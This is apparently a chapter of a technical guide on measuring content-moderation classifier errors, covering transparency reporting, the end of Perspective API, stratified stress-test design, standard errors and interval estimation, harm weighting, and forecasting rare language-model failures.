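Platforms have far more data on their own errors than outside researchers do. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report how they use automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a 2024 regulation specifies that platforms must report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and describe how they calculated the figures.

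Earlier transparency reports were hard to use. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms did not clearly explain how they compiled their statistics. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared these reports from eight large platforms with 630 million entries in the database. All eight platforms had problems with the formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data, and some platforms' reports contradicted their database entries.

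Even complete and consistent error figures would be hard to interpret. Accuracy is not very useful here because a system that removed nothing would be 99.3% accurate at HateDay's average prevalence of hate speech.

Precision is more useful, but it can differ between languages even if a classifier has the same error rates in all of them. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of hateful posts and wrongly removes 0.2% of the rest. Its precision would be 75% at HateDay's prevalence for German (1.0%) and 55% at its prevalence for English (0.4%). A regulator might wrongly conclude that the platform had neglected English.

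Recall is the hardest to measure. A platform can estimate precision by having people check a sample of removed posts, but the violations it missed are among the posts it left up. Checking only removed content, as a literal reading of the regulation's wording might suggest, would reveal none of them. To find 100 hateful posts at a prevalence of 0.7%, annotators would have to label about 14,000 random posts, and they may have to repeat this for each of the EU's 24 official languages. A platform could instead count only the violations that users report or moderators find, but this would overstate its recall.

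The way a platform checks its removals also affects its measured precision. Suppose a platform counts a removal as wrong only if the user appeals and wins, and that 1% of removals end this way. If only one in five users with a wrongly removed post appeals, and all of them win, the true share of wrong removals is 5%. Two platforms' precision can therefore be compared only if both checked their removals in the same way.

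### The end of Perspective

Perspective was the best model on 10 of HateDay's 12 samples. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026, so as of October 2026 only those who already have access can use Perspective.

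*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and notes that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means that a comment from such a set has a 90% chance of being toxic. On a platform where 1% of comments are toxic, the odds formula gives a comment with the same score about an 8% chance. A moderator who read the score as a probability would greatly overestimate how many flags were correct.

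Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The new scores altered the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. Studies that used Perspective in 2022 and in 2024 may therefore have measured different things.

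Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others can keep studying them. After December, though, nobody will be able to run Perspective on new posts. Developers who want to test whether a new classifier outperforms it on current posts would have to collect those posts and Perspective's scores before the service closes.

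## Designing, weighting and scoring a stress test

A team that builds its own stress test usually wants both a live sample to estimate error rates and a hard set to find faults, so it has to decide in advance which items serve which purpose. Suppose an online forum is about to test a new filter for hateful comments.

### Average errors and corner cases

In 2021, Rostamzadeh and colleagues objected to scores that weight all items and mistakes equally, and criticised tests for ignoring context. A stop sign detector, for example, is tested without regard to whether a pedestrian is near the sign. Drawing test items from the setting where the model will be used does not solve this, because the score is still an average, and rare cases where mistakes do serious harm barely affect it.

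They recommend borrowing two kinds of test from software engineering. Unit tests check a small piece of code on inputs chosen because they might break it, and integration tests check whether the pieces work together. A machine learning team would likewise choose corner cases specific to its task, rank them by the harm a failure would do, and test the model together with the rest of the system. It would also plan the tests from the start of the project and publish the results. For the forum, an integration test might check whether its moderators can keep up with the comments the filter sends them.

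The parallel has limits. A model can pass a test case and fail on a paraphrase of it, so a pass is weaker evidence for a model than for most programs. A list of failed corner cases also doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### From a policy to a grid

The forum starts with the written policy, because nobody can label an item without one. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content under different policies, uses a four-part policy format: a definition of the harm, a list of violations, a list of exceptions, and borderline examples. The forum's exceptions might include quoting hate speech to condemn it.

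The next step is to list the ways comments differ. Language and dialect share a row because each dialect belongs to one language.

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harmless, mild, serious, extreme | 4 |
| Phrasing | Plain, veiled, altered spelling, quotation | 4 |
| Language or dialect | Standard American English, African American English, Standard German, Bavarian, Swahili | 5 |
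| Context | Comment alone, reply to another comment | 2 |
| Target | Seven groups | 7 |

These values have 4 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 7 = 1,120 combinations. With 50 items for each, the forum would need 56,000 items.

Software testers reduce such grids with a covering array, a small set of cases in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. A worked example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) covers every pair with 9 of its 34 valid cases. The forum would need at least 35 cases, because each of the seven targets must be paired with each of the five language varieties. Its array would include a veiled comment in Swahili and a Swahili comment about women, but perhaps no veiled Swahili comment about women, so it could miss a fault that occurs only when all three are combined.

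An array that covers every pair can also miss faults that pairs cause. If the filter fails on half of all veiled Swahili comments and the array contains only one such comment, the forum has a 50% chance of missing the problem. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, therefore judges a reduced set of cases by the failures it finds rather than by the share of inputs it covers.

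The forum can use the array to explore and measure error rates only for a few larger slices. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for analysing model performance, similarly lets users set a minimum slice size and limit how many attributes they combine.

### Collecting and labelling the items

Suppose the forum uses the three slices from the earlier example: clear comments, borderline comments and comments with unusual wording. A comment that is both borderline and unusual counts as unusual, so the slices don't overlap. If 15% of comments are unusual, moderators will need to sort about 5,000 random comments to find 750 for that slice, which is the smallest. They will also find more than enough for the other two.

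A language model could do the sorting, but the forum would have to check the results. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted text into 24 categories, including levels of severity, with 89% accuracy.

A random sample of comments contains few violations, so a forum must look for more of them to measure recall. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which studies expressions of grievance, describes three samples: one drawn at random, one of sentences that a word list scores highly, and one of sentences that it scores near zero. The second measures how often the list's high scores are right, and the third measures how much the list misses. Only the random sample, or a stratified sample reweighted to match a stated population, supports claims about all sentences.

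Some combinations are so rare that people have to write the items. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation model built for local languages, native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote 391 cases. Every label had at least five. Five cases can expose a serious weakness, but a model that gets all five right could still fail on up to 45% of such items. Only 82 of the 391 cases were harmless, so there is little evidence about false alarms in each language.

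Items close to either side of a boundary are especially useful. *FlexGuard* (2026) samples test items across five severity levels, so strict and lenient policies both have enough items above and below their cutoffs. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes the small guard model tested on Bluesky posts, includes at least one closely related category for every harm category, so a classifier has to tell the two apart instead of merely detecting that something is unsafe. The model's developers also designed the test categories separately from the training categories and used different language models to write the test items.

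The labels have to be more accurate than the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook gives a formula for the failure rate that an imperfect judge will report. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter on adversarial testing, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of correct results that it calls failures. If 2% of the forum's labels are wrong at random, TPR is 0.98 and FPR is 0.02. A true error rate of 30% would then appear as 30.8%, but a true rate of 1% would appear as 3.0%. The forum should therefore recheck the labels of clear comments that the filter seems to get wrong.

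Finally, the forum lets developers study 250 of the 750 comments in each slice, and someone outside their team keeps the other 500 private. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of contamination. Items from the same comment, author or template must stay in the same set, or developers will indirectly learn about the private items.

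### The weighted estimate and its standard error

The filter's overall error rate is the sum of each slice's share in use, *w<sub>k</sub>*, times its measured error rate, *p<sub>k</sub>*. If the forum tests *n<sub>k</sub>* independent items from slice *k*, the standard error of this sum is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

In the earlier example, error rates of 1%, 20% and 30% and shares of 60%, 25% and 15% gave an overall rate of 10.1%. With 500 items per slice, the standard error is

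$$\sqrt{0.6^2\cdot\frac{0.0099}{500}+0.25^2\cdot\frac{0.16}{500}+0.15^2\cdot\frac{0.21}{500}} = 0.0060$$

or 0.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 8.9% to 11.3%.

The table compares this plan with three other ways to choose 1,500 items. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Plan | Clear | Borderline | Unusual | Standard error, overall | Standard error, unusual slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
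| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 90/8/2, the old test's mix | 1,350 | 120 | 30 | 1.56 | 8.4 |
| 60/25/15, the mix in use | 900 | 375 | 225 | 0.72 | 3.1 |
| Smallest overall error | 392 | 657 | 451 | 0.59 | 2.2 |

The old test wastes most of its items on the slice where the filter almost never fails. The worst slice, unusual comments, has only 30 items, so its 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

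Sampling by slice makes the estimate more precise even when the mix matches real traffic. A simple random sample of 1,500 comments would have a standard error of 0.78 points instead of 0.72, because it might contain too many or too few unusual comments by chance. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses the same principle to detect smaller changes in search quality.

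The last plan, Neyman allocation, makes *n<sub>k</sub>* proportional to *w<sub>k</sub>*√(*p<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*)). This requires the error rates in advance, so *ReLE* (2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, first estimates how variable the results are from a 5% pilot sample. But a small pilot can miss rare errors. A pilot of 25 clear comments would contain no error 78% of the time, and the rule alone would then assign that slice no further items. Sampling equal numbers from each slice is almost as precise here and requires no pilot.

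### When the mix is unknown

The weights are also uncertain. The forum estimated its shares from 5,000 sorted comments, and their sampling error raises the overall standard error only from 0.60 to 0.63 points. But before a launch there may be no comments to sort, and weights based on another platform's mix could be badly wrong.

In that case, the forum should report each slice, name the worst one, and give a range for the overall error rate. If it expects 10% to 30% of comments to be borderline and 5% to 20% to be unusual, the overall error rate is between 4.4% and 12.5%, before sampling error. A single average would not show that most of this range comes from not knowing what users will post.

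*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) offers another summary, the highest error rate for any group that makes up at least a given share of the population. It then uses that rate to find how small the group can be before the rate becomes unacceptable. With the forum's current shares, the worst 15% of comments have an error rate of 30%, the worst 40% have 23.8%, and the worst 65% have 15%. If the forum can tolerate 15%, any group containing at least 65% of its comments meets that standard. This assumes that the error rate is the same throughout each slice. If the filter does worse on unusual comments in Swahili than in German, the calculation needs finer slices.

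### Templates and small slices

The standard error formula assumes independent items, but a model often gets items from one template all right or all wrong. Suppose the forum replaces its 500 unusual comments with 50 templates, each filled in with ten group names. If the filter gives the same verdict on all ten versions of each template, the slice contains only 50 independent results, and its standard error rises from 2.0 to 6.5 points.

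Results usually fall between independence and perfect agreement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error. For a test of *n* items, unless it is very small, this is practically equal to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here *s<sub>i,c</sub>* is the score on item *i* of cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. If the items in a cluster tend to fail together, their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a test with several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on a test of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. Those 2,500 mathematics items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones, so the translations added information, but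 much less than the same number of new problems would have.

Small slices need another correction. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to zero width if a model makes no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that these intervals were too narrow. With 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was worse in smaller tests, and clustered standard errors did not fix it. For independent items, they recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

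$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. If the filter makes no errors on 30 comments, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. With nine errors in 30, it runs from 17% to 48%.

Data from other slices can sometimes help estimate results for a slice too small to measure alone. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates results for groups with fewer than 25 items from patterns across all the groups. The forum could use such a model to estimate the filter's error rate on veiled Bavarian comments from its results on veiled comments and on Bavarian comments. But if the filter has a special problem with that combination, the estimate may be too low.

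### False alarms among many slices

If the forum compares 20 slices with the overall result at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, assuming the filter is equally good on all the slices and the comparisons are independent. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each slice is tested at the 0.25% level. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this correction for patient groups. The correction also makes real problems harder to detect. In a slice of 50 items with an expected error rate of 20%, the excess has to be about 11 percentage points to be significant without the correction and about 17 with it.

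The worst observed slice also tends to look worse than it is. If all 20 slices have 50 items and a true error rate of 20%, the highest observed rate will typically be around 30%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two clinical models. Only 57 of its 156 patient subgroups were large enough for a reliable comparison, and the largest gap appeared in a subgroup with substantial uncertainty. The forum should retest its worst slice on new items before publishing the figure or retraining the filter.

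Comparing two filters is easier because both can judge the same items. If each filter's score on the unusual slice has a standard error of 2.0 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.9 when they are tested on independent samples. That standard error falls to 2.0 when both judge the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

All comparisons should use the threshold the forum will use in practice. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered X-rays and skin photographs by increasing amounts. The models' AUC often stayed the same while their recall and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold changed, sometimes by different amounts for different groups of patients.

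### Weighting errors by harm

Slice weights account for how often an error happens but not for how much damage it does. In the example from the section on severity, classifier A missed 54 mild posts and 46 severe ones, while B missed 99 mild posts and one severe one. If a missed mild post costs one unit and a missed severe post costs *h* units, the totals are

$$C_A = 54 + 46h, \qquad C_B = 99 + h$$

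They are equal when *h* is 1, so B is better whenever a severe miss is worse than a mild one, regardless of the exact value of *h*.

The choice is harder if B also wrongly flags 300 more harmless posts. If each false alarm has a weight of 1, B is better only when *h* is above about 7.7. The forum could publish this break-even value and let the people responsible for the policy decide whether *h* is above it. If the forum prefers one fixed score, it should set the weights before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose weights that favour a particular filter.

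Forecasting harm in real use requires multiplying each error's harm weight by how often that error occurs in ordinary traffic. A harm-weighted total can justify choosing one filter over another, but it is not an error rate, and its meaning depends entirely on the weights.

### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. If a filter makes no errors on *n* independent items, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. A filter with a perfect result on 1,500 random posts could still have an error rate of 0.2%, or 2,000 errors a day on a platform with a million daily posts. Showing with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 posts would take about 300,000 posts without an error.

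Two research teams have tried to do better for language models, whose responses vary from run to run. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

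The higher figures are not failure rates. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time has about a 98% chance of producing at least one if it is tried 392 times. Two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same number of attempts.

Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's failure probability with importance sampling. They sampled from a version of the model that fails more often and gave each failure a smaller weight to correct for this, much as slice weights correct for oversampling unusual comments. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The ordinary-sampling estimates used for comparison are rough for failures that rare, because 10,000 responses contain only one failure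 on average. Harmless rewording of a request could also change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. They found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

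| One request in | −ln *Q* | Failure probability, *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

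These forecasts assume that the test items and the requests in real use come from the same distribution, but stress tests are meant for cases where that may not hold. Neither paper's main experiments involve moderation classifiers. A filter that always gives the same verdict on a comment has no failure probability between 0 and 1 to extrapolate, although a guard model that samples its verdicts does.

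### Matching claims to numbers

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy therefore has a wider uncertainty interval. If a filter gives the same verdict every time it sees a given comment, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, but its accuracy on comments outside the test is still uncertain.

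| Reported number | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Score on a fixed list of hand-written cases | How the filter handles those cases |
| Error rate on a random sample from one slice | How often it errs on similar comments from the same source |
| Weighted overall error | Its error rate in use, if the shares are right and each slice's items represent real comments |
| Range over several mixes | Its likely error rates before the real mix is known |
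| Worst of many slices | Where to test again |
| Harm-weighted total | Which filter to prefer under the stated costs |
| No errors on *n* random items | An error rate probably below 3/*n* |

The forum's hand-written Swahili comments belong in the first row, however many there are. Weighting them by Swahili's share of traffic would not make them a sample of what Swahili speakers post.

### Refreshing the items

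Language changes and private test items eventually leak, so the forum has to replace some items regularly. It should run its current filter on the old and new items. Suppose the filter is wrong on 20% of the old borderline comments and 26% of the new ones. A successor that is wrong on 22% of the new comments would look worse than the current filter if compared with the 20% in last year's report, but it is better than the current filter on the new comments.

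User-reported failures are useful additions, but they belong on a separate list, excluded from the weighted estimate because of the selection effect. The forum can use that list to check that old faults have not returned.

When a policy changes, the comments need new labels even if the comments themselves stay the same. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps labels under both the original and the revised policy for posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, including 5,000 test posts. If the forum does the same, it can check the filter separately on comments whose correct verdict changed and on those whose verdict should have stayed the same. It can then detect a filter that ignores the new rule or applies it too widely.
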